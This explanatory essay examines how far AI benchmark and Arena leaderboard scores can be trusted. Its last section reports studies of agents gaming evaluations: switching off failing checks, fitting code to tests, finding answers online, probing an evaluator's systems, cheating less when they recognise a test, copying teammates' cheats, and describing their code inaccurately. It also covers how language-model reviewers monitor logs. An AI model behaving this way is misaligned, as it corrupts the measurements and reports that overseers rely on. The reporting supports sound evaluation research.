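Developers have many benchmarks to choose from. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2 per cent appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5 per cent in only one release. The most popular was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, which appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

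Some of this variety has ordinary causes. A new benchmark takes time to spread, and a model that handles speech needs different tests from one that writes code. But 36 of the benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that used them to evaluate its own models. Developers also seem largely undeterred by known errors. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers it had checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. More than 60 per cent of that year's mentions of the test came after the report.

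A developer can also report results on a test that nobody else can run. The first results table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) leaves out SWE-Bench Pro, which appears elsewhere in the announcement, but includes an internal coding benchmark. OpenAI reports scores on that benchmark of 73.1 per cent for its new model and 68.5 per cent for its previous one, but none for rival models. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains or how the company checked it.

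### Comparing against rivals

Scores that developers announce on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the first days of September 2026. Their published DeepSWE scores were 75.4 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 73.7 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie shows that these scores didn't come from one experiment. Meta and Google ran their own models and took their rivals' scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's tables appear to repeat whole rows of figures from Anthropic's announcement.

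The order is different on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where Dan and colleagues ran three of these models themselves with internet access blocked. Fable 5.1 scored 99.1 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 96.9 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9. The tasks are different, so this doesn't prove that the September ranking was wrong.

Marie also found that the same older models had very different scores depending on who published the table.

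| Benchmark and model | In Anthropic's table | In Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Meta published AutomationBench scores for rival models that were far above the scores Anthropic published, so it probably wasn't simply trying to make its rivals look weak. The gap more likely comes from different benchmark versions, harnesses or time limits. Still, a developer has an obvious reason to spend weeks finding the best settings for its own model and little reason to do the same for a rival's. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes an alternative, in which the center runs every model itself with the same setup.

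### Telling practice from real improvement

Developers can reasonably reply that anyone gets better by practicing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept this and say that training on the test task is "not a malpractice".

The right comparison also depends on what the score is for. A customer who wants help with mathematics will use the model as released, so its unadjusted score may be the better guide. However, skill at multiple-choice questions is of little use to a customer who never asks any. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method produces stronger reasoning needs the adjusted score.

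Different explanations for a high score predict different results in further tests.

| Further test | The model remembered answers | The model learned the format | The model improved at the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions in the same format | The advantage disappears | It remains | It remains |
| The same skill in a different format | It shrinks or disappears | It disappears | It remains |
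| Equal practice for every model | It may remain | It disappears | It remains, unless the practice teaches the same skill |

The exception in the last row matters for the 2024 study because working through 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model some mathematics as well as the format of GSM8K. The older models could have caught up partly by getting better at mathematics. Wang and Heckel's method is less open to this objection because it supplies only one correct answer, though their models could still have learned something from practising.

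Results on unrelated tasks can also help show whether a higher benchmark score reflects a better model. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning. One model went from 84 to 89 per cent on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and also gained a few points on coding and finance. Another rose from 46 to 80 per cent on MATH-500 but fell from 64 to 7 per cent on a task that involves judging whether a statement about a table is true. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on that task, so the second model had probably stopped giving its answers in the expected form and may not have lost the underlying ability.

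The most direct evidence would come from training the same model twice, once with the benchmark-like material and once with other material of equal size and quality, and comparing the two versions on tasks that resemble neither set of material. Developers are best placed to do this. The Gemma and Llama 3 developers ran many similar experiments to choose their training data, but they judged the results by benchmark scores.

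## Can a ranking based on users' votes be trusted?

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor asks any question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Developers can't train their models on questions that visitors haven't written yet.

The site started in 2023 as a university research project called Chatbot Arena, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly double its January valuation, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Any customer of the evaluation service whose models also appear on the leaderboard has a stake in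 the ranking.

### From votes to ratings

Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sport. It gives each model a rating *R*, and the chance that model *i* beats model *j* depends only on the gap between their ratings:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

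| Rating gap | Stronger model's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 17 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

Suppose model A beats B in 64 per cent of the votes between them, and B beats C in 64 per cent of theirs. Each gap in rating is then 100 points, so A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76 per cent of the time, even if users have never compared the two. If users do compare them and A wins only 70 per cent of the votes, no three ratings fit all the results exactly, so the software picks the ratings that make the whole set of votes most probable.

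The best models have similar ratings. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model beat the twentieth in only 58 per cent of votes. This is a gap of about 56 rating points, or roughly three per place.

Chance can easily move a score by more than that. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) calculates that a model's rating has a standard error of about 347/√*n* after *n* votes against equally good opponents, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

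*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed criticism of Arena so far. It uses data from about two million comparisons (Arena calls them "battles") and covers 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks, and they disclose this. Arena published a reply to most of their main claims.

### Llama 4 and the private variants

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. To find out which developers did this, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 with a script that prompted the anonymous models for their identity. Arena discards votes when a response reveals a model's identity, and the script always voted for a tie, so the study should hardly have affected the ranking.

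"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private models to Meta, ten to Google, seven to Amazon and none to academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because they rely on models' own answers about who made them, which can be wrong, and 14 other models never gave a usable answer. Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images had 16 more private models from Meta.

Meta ran these tests shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. According to the later conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer that tested 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second. The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, not the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's organisers said that Meta should have made the customisation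 clearer and that its interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They published over 2,000 of the battles and added the public version to the site.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes the interview, which Ars Technica covered in January 2026. Anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because of its rank therefore got a different model from the one users had voted on. The votes may all have been honest, but the rank was still misleading, and it would have been even if Meta had tested only one variant.

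Singh and colleagues also accuse Arena of an "unstated policy" of letting favoured developers test many variants. Arena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, did publish a policy that month, which limits the leaderboard to models that outsiders can use. But Arena's reply also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy was unclear on this. LMArena (2025) added the statement in May.

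Arena denied favouring large developers. It said that anyone could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But some of those nine were part of Singh and colleagues' own experiments. Cohere had not tested privately before, and its researchers learned that others were testing several variants only when they asked Arena why their own model appeared so rarely. The policy therefore favoured developers who knew about it, even if it was open to everyone.

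### What picking the best variant adds

Releasing only the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants inflates an Arena score just as it inflates a benchmark score. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 9.8 points if each variant receives 3,000 votes. Near the top of the leaderboard, that is enough to raise a model by around three places.

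Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more in over a quarter of such tests. But the margins don't help a reader who looks only at the ranks, and Hays and colleagues note that Arena did not allow tied ranks when they wrote in early 2026.

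Variants usually differ, and a developer can gain more by choosing among them. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models scoring between them. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but the revised paper gives two different results. The gain is about 100 points for ten variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for twenty in the main text and an appendix.

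Arena objected to the 100-point figure, saying that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the answer. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The 50-point figure is more believable. To gain 100 points from ten variants, a developer would need the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is more than the gap between first and twentieth place in early 2026. The 100-point figure is also missing from Singh and colleagues' later conference slides. But the 50-point figure also depends on an assumption about how much a developer's variants differ, and the paper's only direct evidence for that is the one pair of Cohere models.

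The two sides' estimates are closer for identical models. The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants at 3,000 votes, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain. The exact value for a bell curve is about 14, which is not far from Arena's 11.

The next table separates luck from real differences, again at 3,000 votes per variant. The last two columns assume that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

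| Variants tested | Luck, if all are equally good | Luck, if they differ | Real advantage over the average variant, if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 2.9 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 35.6 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 4.3 | 42.9 |

New votes remove the inflation due to luck because their errors are independent of the errors that got the variant picked. If Arena discarded the private votes at release, this inflation would average zero from the start. If it adds 3,000 new votes to 3,000 private ones, a 9.8-point gain from luck shrinks to 4.9, and after 27,000 new votes about one point is left. The variant's real advantage remains however many people vote, because voters do prefer it.

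Arena sees this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair point for users who share the taste of Arena's voters, but the practice makes comparisons between developers less reliable. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival by testing several while the rival entered one. The chosen variant is also the best only at winning Arena votes, and it may not be the model the developer wants to release, as Llama 4 showed.

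### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 people had voted after the release. As of April 2026, Arena (2026) marks any score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in, however many variants the developer tested.

However, Arena can now publish a score after fewer votes. Under the 2025 policy, a model generally needed 3,000 votes, or fewer if its rank was already clear. The current minimum is 1,000, though Arena typically collects more. At 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, and the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants would start out about 17 points too high.

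Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every private result permanently and limiting each developer to a few variants at a time, such as three. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test multiple variants, and Arena shares the results with them privately before removing the models. Readers can therefore learn from the label that a score may fall, but not how many other variants the developer tried.

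LMArena defended private testing by saying that it lets the public try new models early and influence them. Publishing every result might well make developers less willing to offer early access, but they would have little reason to call a limit on variants unfair if it applied to everyone.

### Who sees the questions

Testing on Arena also gives developers data. A developer that runs its own model sees every question the site sends to it, while others can ask Arena for a sample of up to 20 per cent. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, compared with 29.7 per cent for 83 open-weight models combined. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, though its developer may restrict how people use it.)

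Arena said that an earlier version of these figures, which gave open-source models 8.8 per cent, had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. It put the share of all open models at 40.9 per cent. The revised paper gives fully open-source models 8.9 per cent, for a total of 38.6 per cent across all open models, so the two now nearly agree on that share. Arena's figure doesn't contradict the separate point that data is concentrated in two companies.

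The data is uneven partly because Arena shows some models more often than others. It favours the best models so that visitors get good answers. Under the 2025 policy, a new model was also five times as likely to appear as an ordinary older one until it had 3,000 votes. Since private variants count as new models, a developer that tests many of them gets more questions. Cohere's share of questions rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent when it increased its variants from one to three.

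Old questions are useful because users ask some of them again. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent were asked again word for word in January. To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of such data in the final stage of training. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. Another AI model compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B.

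| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena replied that ArenaHard has no human voters and doesn't represent the live site. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6 per cent correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's ranking. But a correlation across many models may not hold for one trained specifically on this kind of data, so the experiment doesn't show how far the model would have risen on Arena itself.

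The model's gain on Arena may reflect a real improvement even though its MMLU scores stayed flat, because a multiple-choice test would probably miss an improvement in conversation. Singh and colleagues take the flat scores as a sign that the model had learned to do well only on Arena's kind of question. But a model trained on real users' questions may have become more useful to people who ask similar ones. Those people are not typical of all users, because Arena's visitors lean towards software developers. One released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

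### Models that drop out

Arena regularly retires older models from battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although Arena's official list of retired models included only 47. This happened to nearly 90 per cent of open models, compared with 80 per cent of proprietary ones. Arena has since promised to publish a full list of retired models.

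Retiring models can harm the ranking mainly because the kinds of question visitors ask change over time. English fell from over 80 per cent of questions in April 2023 to about half in January 2025, while Russian rose from 1 per cent to nearly 16 per cent by the end of 2024. A model that is good at Russian but retired early keeps a rating based mostly on English. Its old results also affect the ratings of the models it faced. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

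### Fake votes

Anyone who wants to push a particular model up the ranking first has to recognise it. Asking for its name doesn't work, because Arena discards those votes. But *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which Singh and colleagues cite, showed that attackers can identify models from their answers and target their votes with little effort. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion.

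As a rough example, if a model has won half of its 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, 100 fake wins would raise its win rate to 51.6 per cent and its rating by about 11 points. Arena says a developer gains about the same from 50 private tests. If the model appears in one battle out of twenty, an attacker would need about 2,000 battles to cast those votes, which is tedious by hand but easy to automate.

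Arena's defences are mostly meant to stop such programs. The 2025 policy lists checks for bots, daily limits on votes from one internet address, software that looks for malicious users, and a delay before each leaderboard update so that staff can deal with problems. These make rigging harder, though an attacker with many addresses could get around the daily limit. Three members of Huang, Nasr and colleagues' team also helped write the paper that introduced Chatbot Arena, so people close to the site have taken the problem seriously. Nobody outside Arena knows how much rigging happens, because Arena leaves votes it found suspicious out of the data it releases.

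### Why copies pay

A developer can also get several chances without private testing by publicly releasing the same model under several names. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, it holds five of the 14 entries, so its chance rises to 36 per cent.

Hays and colleagues prove that this isn't limited to evenly matched developers. Given enough models and votes, entering another copy helps any developer whose model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of topping a ranking the developer cares about, such as the one for open-weight models. The proof assumes that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the problem comes entirely from the limited number of votes. A copy also gives every other model a new opponent, which can move ratings up or down, but this effect becomes small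 as votes accumulate.

To estimate the gain, they treated Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the true scores and simulated new votes. On the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, a single copy raised some models by about eight places. The gain was much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair. The best and worst models gained almost nothing, partly because fewer rivals have scores close to theirs.

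### You-Rank-We-Rank

Banning copies would be difficult, since Arena can't inspect a proprietary model and a developer could make each copy slightly different. Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank that works without detecting copies. Each developer ranks its own models, and Arena calculates scores from the votes as usual. If a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, Arena lowers its score to match the other model's.

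Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model whose true score is 1,400, and each copy is equally likely to score 1,410 or 1,390 by chance. The developer has to name one copy as the better before seeing any votes.

| Copy ranked first | Copy ranked second | Best score now | Best score under You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,410 | 1,410 | 1,410 | 1,410 |
| 1,410 | 1,390 | 1,410 | 1,410 |
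| 1,390 | 1,410 | 1,410 | 1,390 |
| 1,390 | 1,390 | 1,390 | 1,390 |
| **Average** | | **1,405** | **1,400** |

Under the new rule, the developer's best score is always the score of the copy it ranked first, so the second copy adds nothing.

The formal guarantee is approximate. When there are many models and *s* votes for each pair, a developer that does anything other than enter each distinct model once can gain at most an amount proportional to 1/√*s*. The gain is the increase in its chances of coming first on the leaderboards it cares about, weighted by their importance to it. Halving this limit takes four times as many votes, so the guarantee is weakest on specialised leaderboards, which get fewer votes and where copying helps most. In the simulations, copies brought almost no benefit on average even on those leaderboards, though a few models rose by up to two places.

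The rule can also make the ranking more accurate, because developers usually know something about which of their models are better. If they rank their own models correctly, the largest error in any score can't increase. In simulations, the rule brought the ranking closer to the truth on all six leaderboards tested, and it generally still did when developers made mistakes. The advantage disappeared only when correcting the order a developer supplied would take about as many swaps of neighbouring models as there were models.

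However, developers may have a reason to give the wrong order. A company might have a strong proprietary model and a slightly weaker open one that could top the open-weight leaderboard. If it ranks the proprietary model first, an unluckily low score for that model will also lower the open model's score, so the company may rank the open model first. Applying the rule separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but the same two models may then appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards.

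Some developers may not know which of their models is better, and a wrong order would distort the ranking however many people voted. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the developer's order only where the models' confidence intervals overlap, so that clear results from voters override it. They also think private testing would be a good way for developers to work out the order, provided that Arena doesn't count those votes in the public ranking.

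The hardest problem is that models arrive one at a time, while the proofs assume that every developer submits and ranks all its models before the voting starts. On a live site, a developer could enter one copy of a model, wait for its score, and then enter another copy and rank it above the first. The first copy's low score wouldn't lower the second's, because the rule only lowers a model's score to match those of models ranked above it. The developer could repeat this until a copy scored well by luck. Requiring new models to be ranked below old ones would stop the trick, but would also prevent a better successor from outscoring the model it replaced. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

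## What happens to a score when the model itself exploits a flaw in the test?

Visitors to Arena judge the answers themselves, but a program usually does the judging in tests of agents, which are AI models that run code, use software tools and sometimes browse the internet. The program checks only what its author thought of. If an agent is asked to fix a bug and makes the checks pass without fixing it, it gets the same score as an agent that fixed the bug. A flaw that allows this is called a task loophole. Agents can find many loopholes because writing code and searching the web give them so many ways to reach a result.

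### Looked-up answers and fooled graders

Hamin and Edelman work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. In late 2025 they sorted the loopholes they had found in CAISI's tests into two groups.

In solution contamination, the agent gets the answer during the test. It may find a published walkthrough, or read a newer version of the software that already includes the bug fix. This can happen even if the benchmark came out after the model finished training. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online.

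In grader gaming, the agent gets the grading program to record a success it hasn't earned. One model switched off a failing check instead of fixing the fault behind it. Others were supposed to attack a server through a specified security flaw but overloaded it instead, which had the effect the grader was checking for.

Hamin and Edelman call it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, making the measurement invalid. CAISI's *Background* explains that whether something counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. It doesn't matter whether the model broke a written rule or understood that the evaluator would object. Looking up an answer doesn't demonstrate the ability to solve the problem, and counting it as a success puts models that stick to the task at a disadvantage.

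### Three audits

CAISI used AI models to search its old test logs, which record every message and command in a run, and people confirmed each successful case.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
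| CVE-Bench, internal version | Bypassed the specified security flaw | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, and the rates differ widely between models. CAISI found that only one of five models, OpenAI's o4-mini, fitted its code to the tests on SWE-bench Verified. It did so on five of 498 tasks, or 1 per cent. Failed attempts were much more common. On Cybench, all 14 models tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a puzzle is solved, and no guess was right.

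In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had models look for a hidden string in a simulated computer system, under rules about what they could attack. AISI counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for 475 runs per model: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI had also set up one task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert.

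AISI reviews logs by hand before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no cheated success that has been counted in them. The cheating rates it reports therefore describe how models behave and are not evidence that its published scores were too high.

The third audit comes from the security firm Dreadnode. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles and web search tools. Each model attempted each puzzle under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. One set had no rule about cheating. The standard rule required the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and prohibited looking for the answer online or in the test's files. The severe rule listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

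| Instructions | Passed | Passed with no sign of cheating | Attempted to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard rule | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Severe rule | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

Without a rule, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating. Under the severe rule, the number of cheated passes fell to 11, across eight models. Web searches fell from 161 runs to 25, but looking for the answer inside the test environment rose from 15 runs to 20. In seven runs under the severe rule, the model broke the rule even though its written reasoning mentioned it.

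### How much of the score was false

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between 41.5 and 26.1 per cent to cheating, which probably overstates how far the score exceeded the models' ability. They flagged a run if the model searched for the puzzle by name, even if it found nothing useful, and a model that looks up an answer might have solved the puzzle anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles when there was no rule, only eight of them cleanly, so by their measure its score was 2.4 times too high. But under the standard rule it solved 20 cleanly.

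A better estimate of how much cheating added compares the raw score without a rule to the clean score with one. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded Grok 4.20's standard-rule runs, which ended before the model had done anything. Among the other 21 models, the raw score without a rule was 42.4 per cent and the clean score was about 36 per cent under either rule, so by this estimate cheating added between six and seven points. The estimate is imprecise for any single model, because each model tried each puzzle only once per set of instructions, and chance alone can change its total by about four puzzles.

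An evaluator who finds cheating still has to decide how to score it. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 20 and cheats on 20. It scores 80 per cent if cheating counts as success, 60 if it counts as failure, and 75 if the evaluator discards the runs where it cheated. Discarding them inflates the score if the model cheated mainly on tasks that were too hard for it.

The score can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, measures the length of the software tasks a model completes half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled human would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 when it discarded the cheated runs, and over 270 when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheated runs left no data on several of the long tasks that mattered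 most to the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

### Why the estimates differ so much

CAISI's 0.3 per cent on Cybench and Dreadnode's 37.1 per cent differ partly because CAISI's figure is a share of all logs and Dreadnode's is a share of passes. Dreadnode's cheated passes make up 15.4 per cent of all its runs without a rule. That is still about fifty times CAISI's rate, but Dreadnode tested newer models and gave them search tools, whereas CAISI's agents had to write their own commands to reach the web. Dreadnode also counted any pass that involved a suspicious search, while CAISI counted only successes that were due to cheating.

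Instructions also explain a good deal about how often models try to cheat. AISI and Dreadnode tested three of the same models, and the table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to cheat.

| Model | AISI | Dreadnode, no rule | Dreadnode, standard rule | Dreadnode, severe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

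AISI's tasks had rules, and its rates are well below those Dreadnode found without a rule but within the range Dreadnode found after adding one. The definitions also differ. AISI counts actions that are outside the task's scope or against its rules. A model with a search tool and no rule against using it has arguably done nothing wrong by looking for a walkthrough, though the result is just as invalid under CAISI's definition.

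How often models cheat may depend most on the task. Kouremetis and colleagues cite earlier METR tests in which models cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on general tasks and over 30 per cent of runs on research engineering tasks. According to MIRI, METR later saw Claude Opus 4.6 attempt to cheat in about 80 per cent of runs on an early version of one benchmark. Rates can be low without internet access. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with built-in shortcuts and found rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent.

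Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. CAISI cites a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made tasks impossible to pass without cheating and found that stronger models generally cheated more often. AISI and Dreadnode found no such trend. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter at least as much as its ability, which would explain why neighbouring models from one company can behave so differently.

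### Lower rates in December 2026

The newest results are better for some developers. On 1 December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a 25-scenario test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0 for Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1), but not wide enough to explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

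A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when told at the start of the instructions that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds, cheating may distort capability scores less, because the model cheats less when it recognises a test, but measured cheating rates may become a worse guide to how often it will cheat for customers.

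### Who gains from an unexamined pass

A developer that wants a high score has little reason to look closely at how the model got it, since checking costs money and can only lower the result. Kouremetis and colleagues read the launch documents of the seven developers in their study. Four had tested their models' hacking ability, and none of those four reported checking the results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated runs from Claude Opus 4.7's software-engineering scores but didn't apply the same check to its hacking tests.

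Benchmark authors have a different interest, because people stop using a test once models have mostly solved it. They therefore have good reason to close loopholes that let models pass. But they probably have less reason to look for tasks whose grading rejects correct work, since those tasks keep the test looking hard. Admitting either fault also casts doubt on results they have already published.

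Flawed graders do more damage when developers use them for training, because rewarding an agent for fooling a grader can teach it to do the same elsewhere. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what a grader rewards, relative to what the user or developer wants. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

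Agents can also copy cheats from each other without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent did. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen none. Evaluators who let agents share notes therefore can't treat their results as independent, since one loophole may spoil many of them.

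### Reading the logs

Evaluators rarely have time to read every log, since runs can be long (Dreadnode's averaged 111 messages), so they usually give the first reading to a language model. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models each read the log along with a list of known cheats, examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. Supplying the intended solution made the models much more reliable on hacking puzzles, where honest work can look suspicious.

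Dreadnode used four steps to check logs for cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each log, a simple program searched it for suspicious commands and queries, the model reconsidered any disagreement, and a person settled those that remained. The team added the search program because the model tended to overlook evidence in logs of more than 100 messages, and the average log in the study was longer than that. Dreadnode didn't measure the model's error rate beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 22 models under test, and had the second-lowest measured cheating rate. The later steps limit any bias, but a second reviewer from another company would have been reassuring.

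Other studies give mixed results on how accurate such reviewers are. Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared them with human reviewers on programming tasks and found them highly effective in unambiguous cases. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a best accuracy of 74 per cent on a related task, judging safety risks in 569 records of agents at work.

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of cheated runs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones. If 10 runs in 1,000 involve cheating, it flags nine of them and about 20 honest runs, so about two thirds of the runs it flags are honest. If 300 runs involve cheating, it flags 270 of them and 14 honest runs. People therefore have to check the flagged runs, especially for the models that cheat least.

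Human reviewers can also miss cheating. peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first blamed bugs in the grader, because Fable 5.2's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in its code differed from the ones it had described.

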